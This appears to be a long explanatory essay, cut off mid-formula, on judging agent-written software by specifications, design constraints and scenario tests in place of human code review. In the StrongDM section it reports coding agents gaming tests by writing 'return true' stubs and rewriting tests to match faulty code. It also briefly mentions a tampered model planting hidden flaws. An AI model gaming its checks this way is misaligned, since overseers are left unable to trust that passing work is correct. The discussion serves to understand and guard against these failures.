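# Clean code when agents write the software: specifications, design constraints and scenario tests as the standard of quality

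## What did clean code mean, and what would replace it?

Source code is the set of instructions that a computer carries out when it runs a program, written in a language such as Java or Python. People read it too, because most software needs correcting and extending for years, often by programmers who never met the author. Clean code is code that another programmer can easily read, understand and change, and programmers have long used the phrase as a near-synonym for good code.

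Coding agents have called that habit into question. A coding agent is a language model that reads, writes and runs code by itself over many steps to fulfil a request. *Writing about Agentic Engineering Patterns* (2026), an introduction to a collection of working practices, treats the ability to run code as the defining feature, because an agent that can run its code can test it and try again without a person directing every step. Some programmers who work with agents no longer read the code the agents write, and instead judge it by how the software behaves and by rules that a machine can check.

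Tests and code review are two older safeguards. A test is a small program that runs a piece of the software with a known input and compares the result with the right answer. Teams collect tests into suites and rerun them after each change, mainly to catch regressions, where a change breaks something that used to work. In code review, a second programmer reads a proposed change before it joins the shared code. The reviewer looks for errors and for problems that tests rarely cover, such as a misleading name or a third copy of the same calculation.

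Both safeguards protect maintainability, which is how easily and safely a person or an agent can correct or extend the code. *Maintainability in the age of coding agents* describes the alternative as a project that no one can safely change. Its examples are the core systems that banks still run in the old language COBOL and the encryption library OpenSSL around the time of the Heartbleed security flaw.

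### The traditional ideal

The best-known account of clean code is Robert C. Martin's *Clean Code* (2008). Its core advice is that functions, the named pieces of a program that each carry out a task, should be small and do one thing. A stranger should be able to tell from a name what a thing is for. The same logic should not appear twice, since a programmer who changes one copy may forget the other. Martin also asked well-known colleagues for their definitions. Grady Booch wanted code that "reads like well-written prose", and Ward Cunningham thought code was clean when each routine is roughly what the reader expected.

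The second edition of Martin's *Clean Code* (2026) includes a function that finds the last Monday, or any other day of the week, before a given date. Days are numbered from 1 for Sunday to 7 for Saturday. In the original version, one block of code checks that the day number is valid, calculates the adjustment through two branches of arithmetic, and returns the new date. Martin moves the check into a function named checkWeekdayArgument and the arithmetic into one named daysBefore. He also simplifies the arithmetic, so that daysBefore subtracts the wanted day's number from the given date's and adds 7 if the result is zero or less. From a Wednesday (4) back to a Monday (2) is 4 − 2 = 2 days, and from a Monday back to a Wednesday is 2 − 4 + 7 = 5 days. The main function shrinks to two lines, and the program behaves as before. Martin reread the example months later and added a note objecting to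 a minus sign.

All this work is for the reader's benefit. Martin justified it in 2008 by claiming that programmers spend well over ten times as long reading code as writing it, because they have to understand the surrounding code before they can add a line. His evidence for the ratio is thin. He replayed keystroke recordings of his own editing sessions and saw that he spent most of the time scrolling through other parts of the program, but he doesn't give the number of sessions or their timings. His argument doesn't need the exact figure, though. If a person has to read code before every change, confusing code costs money each time.

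Martin also describes a company in the late 1980s whose popular product grew slower and less stable with each release until the company failed. An early employee later told him that they had rushed the product to market, made a mess of the code and eventually could not manage it.

The ideal of clean code included testing as well as readability. In the first edition, Dave Thomas, the founder of the software company OTI, defined clean code as having unit tests, which check single pieces of code, and acceptance tests, which check whether a feature does what its users need. Martin agreed that untested code is unclean however elegant it looks. Ron Jeffries, another contributor, repeated four rules that he credits to the programmer Kent Beck, in order of priority: simple code runs all the tests, contains no duplication, expresses every design idea in the system, and uses as few classes and functions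 as possible. Programmers who now want to judge code by its tests are therefore keeping Beck's first rule, but they no longer require that people be able to read the code.

Programmers never agreed on how best to serve that reader. Martin himself called many of his recommendations controversial. In *APOSD vs. Clean Code*, John Ousterhout (2025) announced a written debate with him over "significant disagreements". A similarly titled blog post, *APOSD vs Clean Code*, dates their discussions between September 2024 and February 2025. Ousterhout's book, *A Philosophy of Software Design*, recommends "deep" modules, whose interface (what a user of the module has to know) is much simpler than the code behind it. By that standard, as *Book notes* (2021) summarises it, a function of several hundred lines is acceptable if it is easy to read and simple to call. Very short functions leave the reader with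 many interfaces to learn, each hiding little code. The review *'A Philosophy of Software Design' by John Ousterhout* (2025) replies that splitting a long function gives each part a clear name. The weekday example supports both views, because the main function takes seconds to read but a reader who doubts the arithmetic now has to look in a second place. Martin and Ousterhout also disagreed about comments, the plain-language notes programmers leave in code. Martin mostly regards a comment as making up for a failure to write clearer code, while Ousterhout thinks comments are indispensable. *Discussion between John Ousterhout and Robert Martin*, a partisan summary, claims that Martin could no longer follow a prime-number program from his own book. The second edition of Martin's book has an appendix on the debate.

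### More code than people can read

At some firms, agents now write most of the code. *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (Infobae, October 2026) takes its figure from the securities filing for Anthropic's planned public share sale. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) gives the same share in its headline. Anthropic makes Claude and sells coding agents, so it is an extreme case and its figure is a poor guide to the average company. The figure also doesn't show how much of the code people went on to read.

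Agents multiply the amount of code to review, but people read no faster than before. Three Dots, a site for software developers, argues that the bottleneck has moved from producing code to reading it, and that 50,000 lines from an AI are much harder to review than 50,000 lines from a person. *What is the quality of software that AI writes?* reports one developer's finding that agents commonly wrote two to three times as much code as the task required. In one session, the agent wrote a few hundred lines in half an hour, and the developer then spent four hours getting it to shorten and simplify them. This is one person's experience with mostly Python code, but it suggests that agents create extra work for whoever has to read the result.

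Anthropic warns in its filing that human reviewers may be unable to keep pace with the speed and complexity of autonomous systems, according to *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026). The warning covers agents of every kind, and code review is one of several places it applies.

### Martin stops reading

On 14 April 2026 Martin posted on X that people should stop reviewing AI-written code line by line and should measure it instead. Codeminer42's *Stop Reading AI Code. Start Measuring It. (A Rails Playbook.)* works through his list:

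- test coverage, the share of the code that runs during the tests
- dependency structure, or which parts of the program rely on which
- cyclomatic complexity, a count of the separate paths through a function
- the size of modules
- mutation testing, which makes small deliberate changes to the code to see whether any test fails

The article is by a developer who first dismissed the idea, then admitted to skimming most agent-written changes. On this account, the main question is whether anything else catches mistakes when nobody reads the changes closely.

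By July Martin had gone further. *No-Look Coding and the Five Stages of Grief* (2026), by an engineer who has programmed since 1981 and sides with him, reports that he now read none of the code his agents write and surrounded them with "extreme constraints". Opinion on X split between people who insisted on reading every line and people who thought reading code was a bad habit. Noqta's *Uncle Bob's AI Workflow* (2026) quotes Martin explaining that he does not review a compiler's output either, and has learned to trust a properly constrained AI "within limits".

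His August posts are a little softer and much more informative. *Uncle Bob Stopped Reading the Code* (Goldsmith, 2026) quotes his post of 19 August: "I barely look at the code". In July he had written "none". He explained that reading the code would slow the process down. But he has an agent audit each finished task, and he advises people to read the audit very carefully, especially the list of what the agent did not do. He called the work hard and focused. He estimates that his agents finish small tasks ten to twenty times faster than he could, but that the checks and ceremony he imposes on them reduce the overall gain to about five times. These are one very experienced programmer's impressions of his own projects, not experimental results.

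Martin still wants code to be tidy, but who cleans it and who checks it have changed. In Clean Coders' *Agentic Discipline 6*, a demonstration on his training site, one of a team of six agents has the title Cleaner. As Codeminer42 observes, the limits on complexity and module size in his April list are mechanical versions of principles he spent a career teaching to people.

That makes the contrast with 2008 smaller than it looks, but doesn't remove it. The podcast Working Code's *Slop Is the New Clean* (2026) compares the ten-to-one ratio with his new practice and asks who clean code is for once machines do the reading. One possible answer is that the ratio still holds, but agents now do the reading. *Clean Code for AI Agents* (2026) takes this view and argues that most of Martin's old advice still applies, because an agent also has to find its way around a program before changing it.

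### Three claims to keep apart

The proposal replaces the human reader with a check of whether the software conforms to its specification and design constraints. A specification is a written statement of what the software must do, and people or machines judge the code against it. A design constraint is a rule that limits how anyone may build the software, such as a ban on the part that draws the screen accessing the database directly. A scenario describes a user's task from start to finish, such as ordering a book and then cancelling the order, and a team runs it against the finished software to see whether the user would be satisfied.

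In 2008, in a passage headed "There Will Be Code", Martin dismissed the prediction that business people would soon generate programs from specifications. He argued that a specification detailed enough for a machine to execute already is code, and that machines would never turn vaguely stated needs into programs that meet them perfectly. Agents now produce working programs from ordinary prose, but those programs may not meet the need, and anyone who chooses not to read the code has to check this in some other way.

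The debate over "no-look" coding involves at least three claims, though the people arguing often treat them as a single position. Different evidence bears on each claim.

1. *People need not read the code.* This concerns the use of human attention. It holds if other checks catch what a reader would have caught, or enough of it, at a lower cost.
2. *Readability no longer matters.* This concerns the code itself. It holds only if confusing code does no harm to anyone or anything that later has to work on it, agents included.
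3. *Conformance is sufficient evidence of quality.* This concerns proof. It holds if software that meets its specification, keeps to its constraints and passes its scenarios has nothing important left to show.

A person can accept that people need not read the code and reject the rest, roughly as Frederic Bouchery (2026) does in *I No Longer Read My Agents' Code*. He reviews the specification rather than the code, but he uses coding rules and static analysis, the automatic inspection of source code without running it, to keep the code readable "for the day someone has to read it after all". His agent turns plain-language tests into a script that returns a verdict without calling a language model. He relies on conformance to these tests every day, but concedes that the verdict is only as good as the test.

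Codeminer42 makes a similar distinction. A program can pass every measurement and still contain a security hole, become very slow under load, corrupt data when two requests arrive at once, leak memory for a week until it crashes, or implement the wrong feature. Well-chosen scenarios would expose some of these faults, such as the slow response, so the list counts against Martin's particular measures more than against conformance in general. In *Recent Changes*, Martin Fowler (2026) says that automated testing becomes problematic when agents write both the program and its tests, a difficulty that better measures would not obviously solve.

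*What is the quality of software that AI writes?* describes people who go beyond the claim that readability no longer matters and look forward to "dark" software factories, in which nobody ever inspects the source code. They call source code the new assembly code, after the low-level language that most programmers stopped writing once compilers could produce it. The article also lists replies to this view: people sometimes have to debug a program, auditors may have to examine it for compliance, and clear code may help the agents themselves. *Maintainability in the age of coding agents* considers the most radical option, in which a model regenerates the whole program for each new feature, but still prefers a maintainable program because each change then involves touching and reviewing less code. Three Dots rejects even the more modest claim about reading, at least for software in production,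 because it considers the risk of an outage too great and wants people to be able to answer for what they ship.

Of the three, the claim about conformance matters most. If it is true, nobody has to read code to judge it, though people might still read it to find a fault or learn how the system works. If it is false, a team that does not read its code is gambling that its checks miss little. Readability is easier to separate, because a team can write part of it into the constraints. For example, once a rule caps the length of a function, keeping functions short becomes a matter of conformance, which a machine can enforce.

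Martin's own practice fits that description. He has almost stopped reading the code, and he makes his agents keep it tidy. He seems reluctant to treat conformance as enough, since he trusts his agents only "within limits" and still reviews their audits himself.

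## Can a written specification serve as the standard that code is judged by?

A team that judges code by conformance needs something for the code to conform to. Teams that work this way usually write it in ordinary prose, and since 2025 the practice has had a name. In spec-driven development, people and agents settle on a specification first, and an agent then writes the code from it. Böckeler (2025), in *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development*, tried three tools that carried the label and found that they differed a good deal. She sorted the practice into three degrees, which Piskala (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development*, also uses:

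- **Spec-first:** the team writes a specification before the code and may drop it once the code works.
- **Spec-anchored:** the team keeps the specification beside the code and updates both whenever the software's behaviour changes. Tests based on the specification fail if the two drift apart.
- **Spec-as-source:** people edit only the specification, and a machine generates the code from it again after each change.

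A specification that the team drops after the first version can help an agent write that version, but the team can't use it to judge later changes. Piskala recommends the spec-anchored approach for most production software. The spec-as-source approach is already routine in parts of the car industry. Engineers there draw control systems as diagrams in Simulink, test the diagrams by simulation and generate C code that nobody edits by hand. Tessl, one of the tools Böckeler tried, is meant to generate general software from prose in the same way, and it puts a comment at the top of each generated file telling people not to edit it. The other two tools, Amazon's Kiro and GitHub's Spec Kit, looked spec-first to her in practice, although GitHub had described its specifications as living documents.

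### From a request to working code

Spec Kit is an open-source toolkit that adds a series of commands to a coding agent. GitHub's *Quick Start Guide* follows an example called Taskify, a planning tool for small teams, through nine steps:

1. **Constitution.** The developer sets principles for the whole project, for example that the program must validate everything a user types.
2. **Specify.** The developer describes in a few sentences what to build: five users, three sample projects, tasks that move across columns from "To Do" to "Done", and no login for now. The agent expands this into a specification.
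3. **Clarify.** The agent asks about anything vague, such as who may comment on a task, and writes the answers into the specification.
4. **Plan.** The developer chooses the technology, and the agent produces a technical design.
5. **Checklist.** The agent lists questions about the quality of the requirements, and a reviewer ticks off those that the specification satisfies.
6. **Tasks.** The agent splits the design into tasks and puts them in order.
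7. **Analyze.** The agent looks for conflicts and gaps between the specification, the plan and the task list.
8. **Implement.** The agent writes the code.
9. **Converge.** The agent compares the code with the three documents and adds a task for anything missing. The developer repeats the last two steps until the agent finds no more gaps.

For smaller features the guide leaves out the constitution, clarify, checklist and analyze steps.

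GitHub's *Spec-driven development with AI* (2025), the post that launched Spec Kit, has the agent generate the full specification from a high-level prompt, while the person mainly reviews documents. Another agent makes the final check of conformance by reading the prose and the code. Böckeler found the reviewing tedious because the documents repeated each other and the existing code, and she wrote that she would rather review the code. In her trials, Kiro turned one small bug into four "user stories" with 16 acceptance criteria, the conditions that finished software has to meet. Spec Kit's agent mistook notes about existing parts of a program for new requirements and built the same parts again. Her trials date from September 2025, and both the agents and the tools have improved since. For instance, the workflow she described did not yet have a converge step.

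### What "within 30 days" leaves open

Suppose an online shop's specification contains the sentence "refunds are allowed within 30 days". Any customer would understand it, but whoever writes the program has to settle several more questions:

- Do the 30 days start at payment, dispatch or delivery?
- Is day 30 included?
- Is a day a period of 24 hours or a date on the calendar, and if it is a date, in whose time zone?
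- Does the customer have to ask within the limit, or does the shop have to pay within it?
- Can a customer who bought three items return one of them, and does the shop refund the postage?

Here are two short Python functions that an agent might write. Both start counting at the moment of purchase.

```python
# Program A: 30 periods of 24 hours
def refund_allowed(bought, asked):
    return asked - bought <= timedelta(days=30)

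# Program B: 30 calendar days in the shop's time zone
def refund_allowed(bought, asked):
    first = bought.astimezone(SHOP_ZONE).date()
    last = asked.astimezone(SHOP_ZONE).date()
    return last - first <= timedelta(days=30)
```

A customer buys a lamp at 10:00 on 1 June and asks for a refund at 15:00 on 1 July. That is 30 days and 5 hours later, so program A refuses. Program B counts 30 days between the two dates and allows the refund. Both programs conform to the sentence and pass the obvious tests, which check that a request after 10 days succeeds and one after 45 days fails. The time zone matters too. If the shop is in New York and the customer is in London, program B accepts a request made at 02:00 on 2 July in London, because it is still 1 July in New York. A version that used the customer's dates would refuse it. Neither program handles partial refunds.

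More careful wording removes some of the choices. Kiro's *Requirements-First Workflow* has the agent write requirements in a fixed pattern. The shop's refund requirement might read: "WHEN a customer requests a refund no later than the 30th calendar day after purchase, in the shop's time zone, THE SYSTEM SHALL refund the price of each returned item." Program A no longer conforms, but this wording still doesn't settle the question of postage.

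Some tools now search for such gaps. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that in May 2026 Amazon added a feature to Kiro that combines a language model with a solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical statements can all be true together. Kiro's *Requirements analysis* explains the method. The model translates a requirement into formal logic several times, and the solver groups the translations that give the same result for every possible input. If nearly all of them fall into one group, Kiro accepts that reading. If they are spread across many groups, the requirement needs rewording. If a few readings account for most of them, Kiro finds a situation in which the top two give different results and asks the user to choose. Amazon's example is "remove the record", which could mean erasing it or hiding it from users while keeping it for auditors. In the shop example, the lamp returned on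 1 July would be a good case to ask about.

The solver can also find contradictions that a person would easily miss. In one of Kiro's examples, a shop must fulfil every order a customer submits if the goods are in stock, and must not fulfil an order it has cancelled and refunded. Each rule is sensible alone, but no program can obey both if a customer resubmits a cancelled and refunded order for goods in stock.

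This method finds an ambiguity only when the model translates the same requirement in different ways. If every translation assumed 24-hour days, Kiro would detect no ambiguity and the shop would get program A without anyone having chosen it. Kiro's developers concede that people leave a lot of background knowledge out of their requirements, such as the fact that a shop cannot refund the same payment twice, and that only users know what they meant.

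Vague wording makes models' results worse. Kiro cites Larbi and colleagues (2025), who took clear programming prompts and made them ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory, after which models' success rates on the first attempt fell by 20–40%. It also cites Yang and colleagues (2025), who found that prompts with missing requirements were about twice as likely to produce worse results when the model or the prompt changed. This is a problem for anyone who regenerates code from a specification, because a new model may fill an old gap differently, which would change the shop's refund policy without anyone having edited it. Both studies used models that are now old. A stronger model will make fewer mistakes, but it still can't determine which policy the shop wanted if the specification doesn't state it.

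### Rebuilding a program from its specification

Monperrus (2026), in *Bootstrapping Coding Agents: The Specification Is the Program*, goes furthest in treating prose as the program. He had a language model write a 926-word specification for a simple coding agent, covering its commands, its error handling and the loop in which it calls tools and reads the results. He then asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to implement the specification in a single Python file. He gave the resulting agent the same specification and request, and it wrote a second version of itself. He checked both versions by hand and found that they satisfied the specification. He concludes that people should review the specification, which takes an engineer under five minutes to read, and treat the code as something they can discard and regenerate.

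The experiment shows that a short specification can be enough to produce a working program. But Monperrus checked the two versions against the specification, not against each other, so they may behave differently in cases it doesn't cover. A simple coding agent is also an easy case, because it is a small program that relies on a language model for the difficult work, and the model's training data probably includes many public examples of such agents. Monperrus leaves open whether the method extends to specifications of 10,000 words or more, although he cites StrongDM's 34,900-word specification as an encouraging sign.

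Monperrus's most useful suggestion is a test for the specification itself. Two engineers or two different models work from it independently, and someone compares what the resulting programs visibly do. Any difference points to something the specification has to settle. He reports no trial of this test. It would work well on the refund sentence if one model wrote program A, the other wrote program B, and somebody thought to try a request on the afternoon of the thirtieth day. It would reveal nothing if both models made the same assumption.

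Others doubt that prose can become precise enough without turning into code, a point Martin argued in 2008. In Haskell for all's *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (2026), Gabriella Gonzalez examined the specification of Symphony, an OpenAI program that manages coding agents. OpenAI invites readers to have an agent build Symphony from this document in any language. Gonzalez found that it contained database fields, a formula for the delay between retries and whole algorithms in a notation close to code, but was only a sixth as long as OpenAI's own implementation. She asked Claude Code to build Symphony in Haskell. The result had several bugs, and after Claude fixed them at her request, the program made no progress on the sample task of creating an empty repository.

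This was one attempt, in March 2026 and in a less common language, so it is weak evidence about what agents can build now. Gonzalez's argument about effort is stronger. If a specification must settle every choice that matters, someone has to think each one through, and writing in English doesn't make that quicker. Imperial College London's *The Specification Spectrum* suggests that specifications probably take more thought per line than code does, because a programmer who writes code by hand works out a mental specification along the way.

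### Turning rejected repairs into rules

Often nobody knows all the rules at the start. A shop may decide how to treat day 30 only after a customer complains. Castle and Rubeck (2026), in *Agentic Synthesis against Counterexample-Supplemented Sketches*, propose a way to build the specification from such cases. The team begins with a "sketch", a partial account of the rules in prose and code-like notation, and an agent writes a program from it. When an expert rejects one of the program's answers, the expert supplies the right answer and the reason for it. If the sketch already covers the case, the agent repairs only the program. If the rule is missing or wrong, a person with authority over the rules must approve the correction, and the agent then adds the general rule to the sketch and changes the code.

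The demonstration is a program that recommends cats. One owner wants a large, fluffy, affectionate cat and has an allergy. The program suggests a Persian, which fits the preferences best but breaks the allergy rule. The approved answer is a Siberian. An agent could fix this by making an exception for one customer, but the method requires it to record the principle that preferences never override a hard rule such as an allergy. In the refund example, the shop would record "count calendar days in the shop's time zone" and keep the lamp as a test case.

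Every so often the team deletes the program and has an agent rewrite it from the sketch alone, to check whether the sketch contains what the team has learned. Castle and Rubeck tested three versions of the program on 21 cases that the agent had not seen. The program rebuilt from the current sketch passed 17, the one rebuilt from the original sketch and the raw list of corrected examples passed 14, and the one that the agent had kept repairing passed 16. They ran this once, with one small model and one order of cases, so a gap of three cases could easily be luck. When they gave the agent a complete specification from the start, its program passed all 21. They conclude that if a team already knows its rules, writing them down first is simpler.

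### Who writes the specification?

In spec-driven development, people are meant to keep control of the specification and leave the code to the agent. Pinto, de Freitas and Ribeiro (2026), in *Is This Code Mine?*, tested this in a university course in Latin America. In autumn 2026, 18 pairs of students, most of them close to graduating, had one week to build an application of at least 100,000 lines with agents. They had to write each specification before its code and label each commit (a saved change to the project) with the agent that had produced it.

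The projects contained 277 specifications. Agents committed 69% of them, and students declared only 1% to be handwritten. The other 30% had no label, so the agents' true share may be higher. Some of the prompts for these specifications were very short, and one was just "you can write the spec". One specification in seven was committed together with the code it described, so nothing in the project's history shows that it guided the work. Only 12% changed after coding began. One team rewrote its project's history to make it look as if specifications had existed from the first day.

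The students could fairly say that they were using the tools as the makers intend, since Spec Kit's agent drafts the specification too. The agents' specifications were also more thorough than the unlabelled ones: 91% listed acceptance criteria, against 73%. What matters then is how carefully people review what the agent drafts, which the researchers did not measure directly. They did survey 33 of the 36 students about ownership:

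| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of the ideas that students credited to themselves | 50% (median) |
| Share of the code that students credited to themselves | 20% (median) |
| Agreed that the specification was truly theirs | 33% |
| Agreed that the code was truly theirs | 27% |
| Disagreed that they could explain any part of the code to a colleague | 58% |
| Could not modify the code without the agent | 55% |
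| Felt responsible for defects in the code | 52% |

Students who had read more of the generated code felt more ownership of it and said they knew it better. How much of a team's specifications an agent had written made no visible difference. One student said that tests kept passing and features seemed to progress while parts of the specification remained unimplemented.

The size target makes this a poor model of professional work. Only three teams reached it, all by generating code their applications never used, and several students blamed the target and the deadline for how little they had reviewed. The findings on ownership also rely on feelings that students reported to their own instructor. Still, the results suggest that requiring specifications won't by itself make anybody think about them. Pinto and colleagues recommend that courses either have students write the first draft or grade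 the students' changes to the agent's draft.

### The comparison with compilers

Martin's comparison between agents and compilers, whose output he doesn't read either, is popular. kau.sh's *agent compilers* attributes a version of it to Linus Torvalds. Dash (2026), in *Coding agents as the new compilers*, remembers programmers who at first inspected the assembly code their compilers produced, but stopped as they learned to trust the tool. According to Noqta, Martin remembers having to check a faulty compiler's output line by line in the late 1970s and write a filter to correct it. *No-Look Coding and the Five Stages of Grief* adds that programmers read code for fifty years only because specifications and comments were so often wrong, and asks whether anyone studies the cache design of each new processor before using it.

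Programmers did learn to trust compilers by using them, and they may learn to trust agents in the same way. But a compiler starts from a program whose meaning the programming language already defines. It can choose among many sequences of machine instructions, but all of them must produce the result that the language requires. If two compilers turn the same program into software that gives different answers, either one of them has a bug or the programmer has relied on something the language leaves undefined, which programmers treat as a mistake. Programs A and B also give different answers, but neither agent has made an error, because the sentence about refunds allowed both.

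An agent that wrote program A every time would still have decided the shop's refund policy without telling anyone. Better agents don't solve this problem, because the missing information is in the shop owner's head. It is a more basic problem than unpredictability, which people often object to in agents and which Böckeler saw when she ran Tessl several times on one specification and got different code. The comparison works much better where the specification is written in a formal language with a fixed meaning, as with the car industry's diagrams, or where a computer can prove that the code meets a specification written in logic.

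Reading the code was one way to discover such decisions. A reviewer who saw a limit of 30 times 24 hours might have asked whether the shop meant that. Monperrus advises looking for gaps by checking whether the specification describes each tool call and error condition in the generated code, so someone or something still has to read the code. An agent could do this and report the decisions it found. Reading that report would be a better use of a reviewer's time than reading every line of code.

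Monperrus warns that a tampered model could insert a hidden flaw into every program it generates, however carefully people had reviewed the specification. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, showed in 1984 that a tampered compiler could do this to every program it built, including later versions of itself, and leave no trace in the source code.

The people who make the comparison mostly make a weaker claim than the slogan does. Dash wants conformance tests to include testing by people, with a named person accountable for the result. Noqta reports that Martin writes the acceptance tests together with the agent, which may not change them without permission, and that the agent writes the unit tests alone. According to the same second-hand account, Martin would still read the code in some cases, including security-critical code and financial transactions. The refund program would be one of these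 cases.

### An earlier attempt

Programmers have tried to generate business software from specifications before. Early in her career, Böckeler worked on projects that used model-driven development, in which teams described a program in diagrams or a special-purpose language and built their own generators to turn the description into code. In her account, it never caught on for business applications because the descriptions were at an awkward level of abstraction and brought too much overhead and too many constraints. Language models remove some of that burden because teams can write specifications in prose and don't have to build a generator. But the older descriptions had a strict structure, so software could help teams keep them valid, complete and consistent, and the generator's output was predictable. She worries that a team working from prose could end up with both the inflexibility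 of model-driven development and the unpredictability of language models.

Kiro's analysis partly addresses this by translating the prose back into logic that software can check. Codeplain, which sells a spec-as-source tool, partly addresses it with a structured language for specifications. Its chief technology officer, Predrag Radenkovic, told Crnjanski in *The Real Source of Truth Is No Longer Code* that the company designed the language because free-form specifications are hard to validate. The language is a step back towards model-driven development. Radenkovic also thinks that engineers are not especially good at writing precise specifications but will review them thoroughly, so agents draft them. The student projects are a reason to doubt that engineers will review them thoroughly, though his customers are professionals with more at stake.

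Radenkovic's strongest example is integrations, the code that connects a company's software to other companies' systems. He says about 5% of them break each month because the other company changed something. When the intent is written in a specification, an engineer makes a small edit to it, regenerates the code and runs tests that Codeplain derives from the specification alone. Microsoft's *Spec-Driven Development* (2026) reports a comparable gain on one internal project, where adding a new type of asset now takes a few days instead of two to three weeks. The team did this by writing one reusable specification and recording only what differed for each new type, so some of the improvement probably came from the reusable design. Microsoft advises against putting every change through the full process. Both companies are promoting their own tools, and neither gives a controlled comparison.

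Radenkovic says the approach works best where a machine can check all of the behaviour against the specification on its own, as with integrations or programs that move data between systems. He does not think anyone can yet check a user interface this way, which leaves out much of the software that people use directly. To cover such software, some teams run scenarios against the finished product.

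## How do scenario tests kept outside the codebase judge software?

StrongDM sells software that controls which people and programs can access a company's servers, databases and online services. In July 2025 its chief technology officer, Justin McCarthy, started an AI team with Jay Taylor and Navan Chauhan. On the first day they agreed to write no code by hand, at first just to see how far they would get. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) gives the two rules they arrived at: people may not write the code, and they may not review it either. In what McCarthy calls a software factory, people supply specifications and scenarios, and agents write, run and revise the code until it meets them.

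McCarthy traces the idea to October 2024, when Anthropic released an improved version of its Claude 3.5 model. Earlier models' mistakes accumulated over a long task until the program stopped working, but he says that long tasks began to make a program more correct with the new model.

The team did not get far until it added tests, and then the agents started taking shortcuts. McCarthy's example is a function containing only the line "return true". If the function decides who may open a database, and the only test checks that an administrator can, the function passes but lets everybody else in too. An agent can also cheat by rewriting a test to match faulty code, because the test is in the codebase (the files that make up the program), where the agent can edit it. Larger tests have the same weakness if they are kept there.

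The team therefore wrote scenarios and kept many of them outside the codebase. Agents carry out each scenario on the running software, and the record of what happened goes to a model judge, a language model that decides whether an output is acceptable. In *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software*, Willison (2026) credits the idea to the scenario testing Cem Kaner described in 2003. He compares it to hiring an outside team of testers, which is expensive but works well.

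### Working copies of Okta and Slack

The team's software managed permissions across several online services, so a realistic scenario had to involve those services. For example, a new employee might get an account in Okta, which handles company logins, and then ask for access to a folder in Google Drive. Running thousands of these scenarios an hour against the real services would have exceeded their usage limits and triggered their abuse detection, so the team had agents build working copies of Okta, Jira, Slack, Google Docs, Google Drive and Google Sheets. A screenshot from November 2025 shows simulated employees introducing themselves in the copy of Slack.

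As Willison understood the method, the team gave an agent the full public documentation of a service's API, the set of requests it accepts from other programs. The agent wrote a copy of the service that answered those requests in the same way, and later added a simple user interface. Taylor explained afterwards that the team also required the copy to work with all of the most popular client libraries, the ready-made code that developers use to connect to a service. According to StrongDM's *Digital Twin Universe*, the team then compared each copy with the live service until it stopped finding differences. A copy also lets a team replay a run under identical conditions and cause failures that would be dangerous in the live service.

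The client libraries and the live comparison matter because they can reveal mistakes in the documentation. If agents build both the product and the copied service from the same documentation, a mistake in it ends up in both, and every scenario passes.

Suppose the real login service takes 30 seconds to cut off an employee after an administrator closes their account, but the copy does it at once. A scenario in which a dismissed employee tries to open a database will pass on the copy, even though in real use the employee would have half a minute to download files. A copy that rejects requests the real service accepts is less dangerous, but agents will waste effort working around a problem that doesn't exist. A program that sends a thousand requests a minute will also run smoothly on a copy without usage limits, but the real service may block it.

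Agents can also adapt to an unrealistic environment without anyone noticing. In one task from *OWE-Bench* (2026), a set of long engineering tasks, an agent had to handle bearing data from machines it had not seen. It trained its solution on a simulator it had built, which was far easier than the new machines, and lost points as a result. StrongDM is right to compare its copy with the live service, but the comparison finds only the differences that somebody thinks to look for, and it goes out of date. Radenkovic's integrations break because other companies keep changing their services, and for the same reason a copy that is several months old may no longer match the service.

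### The older form: Given, When, Then

Teams wrote tests as short stories long before coding agents existed. Gherkin, the notation of the testing tool Cucumber, has a fixed pattern. For the shop's refund rule, a test could look like this:

```gherkin
Scenario: Refund on the 30th day
  Given a customer bought a lamp for $40 at 10:00 on 1 June
  When the customer asks for a refund at 15:00 on 1 July
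  Then the shop refunds $40
```

For each line, a programmer writes a small piece of code called a step definition. The first creates the purchase, the second sends the request and the third compares the refund with $40. Program A, which counts 24-hour periods, fails this test, and program B, which counts calendar days, passes it. The results are the same on every run.

A scenario in StrongDM's style might read: "Maria bought a lamp on the morning of 1 June. On the afternoon of 1 July she decides it is too bright and wants her money back. She should get the full price and know when to expect it." Nobody has to write step definitions, because an agent can follow the story through whatever screens the shop has. A judge can also consider whether Maria would understand the message she gets, which is hard to express as an exact comparison. McCarthy's team also wanted this kind of test because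 parts of its software used language models, so a correct reply could be worded differently each time. However, the team gave up exact, repeatable verdicts by using it.

*Benchmarking LLM Agents for Behaviorally Adequate Test Generation from Software Requirements* (2026) points out that a Gherkin test can pass even when every step definition is empty. A manager who reads the three lines about the lamp would see a sensible test even if it checked nothing.

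In *Building Attractor*, a discussion on the forum Hacker News, one programmer insisted that scenarios written by agents are just renamed tests and no more reliable. Another replied that an agent using the product as a customer would gets evidence from the software itself, which is better than a second agent's opinion of the code. The first is right that end-to-end tests are old, and the second has a point, though it applies equally to Gherkin. StrongDM changed both where the tests are kept and how they are judged, but a team can adopt one change without the other. For example, it could keep the lamp test outside the codebase, check the $40 exactly, and use a model to judge only the wording of the message.

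### What a satisfaction score can hide

With a model judge and software that varies from run to run, "all tests passed" is no longer a natural result. McCarthy's team replaced it with a fraction that it calls satisfaction:

satisfaction = runs that would probably satisfy the user ÷ all observed runs, over all scenarios

McCarthy doesn't say what score the team requires before a release, or whether some scenarios count for more than others. If they all count the same, the score can be high even when one scenario always fails. For example, if a team runs each of 40 scenarios 25 times, and one fails every time while the other 39 always succeed, the score is 975 out of 1,000, or 97.5%.

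A score of 97.5% can mean that one scenario in 40 always fails or that every scenario fails once in 40 runs, and the two call for different repairs. If the scenario that always fails checks that a dismissed employee loses access, the product has a security hole that anyone can reproduce. The team can also raise the score to 98.75% without touching the code, by adding 40 easy scenarios that always succeed.

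A separate score for each scenario would reveal the problem, and a team can require that certain scenarios never fail. The team then needs enough runs to notice a rare failure, because a scenario that fails once in 50 runs will pass ten runs in a row about four times in five.

### A lenient judge

Somebody or something has to decide which runs would satisfy the user, and a model judge makes two kinds of error. Let *s* be the true share of good runs, *a* the share of bad runs that the judge accepts, and *b* the share of good runs that it rejects. The accepted runs consist of the good ones that it doesn't reject and the bad ones that it lets through:

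observed = s(1 − b) + (1 − s)a

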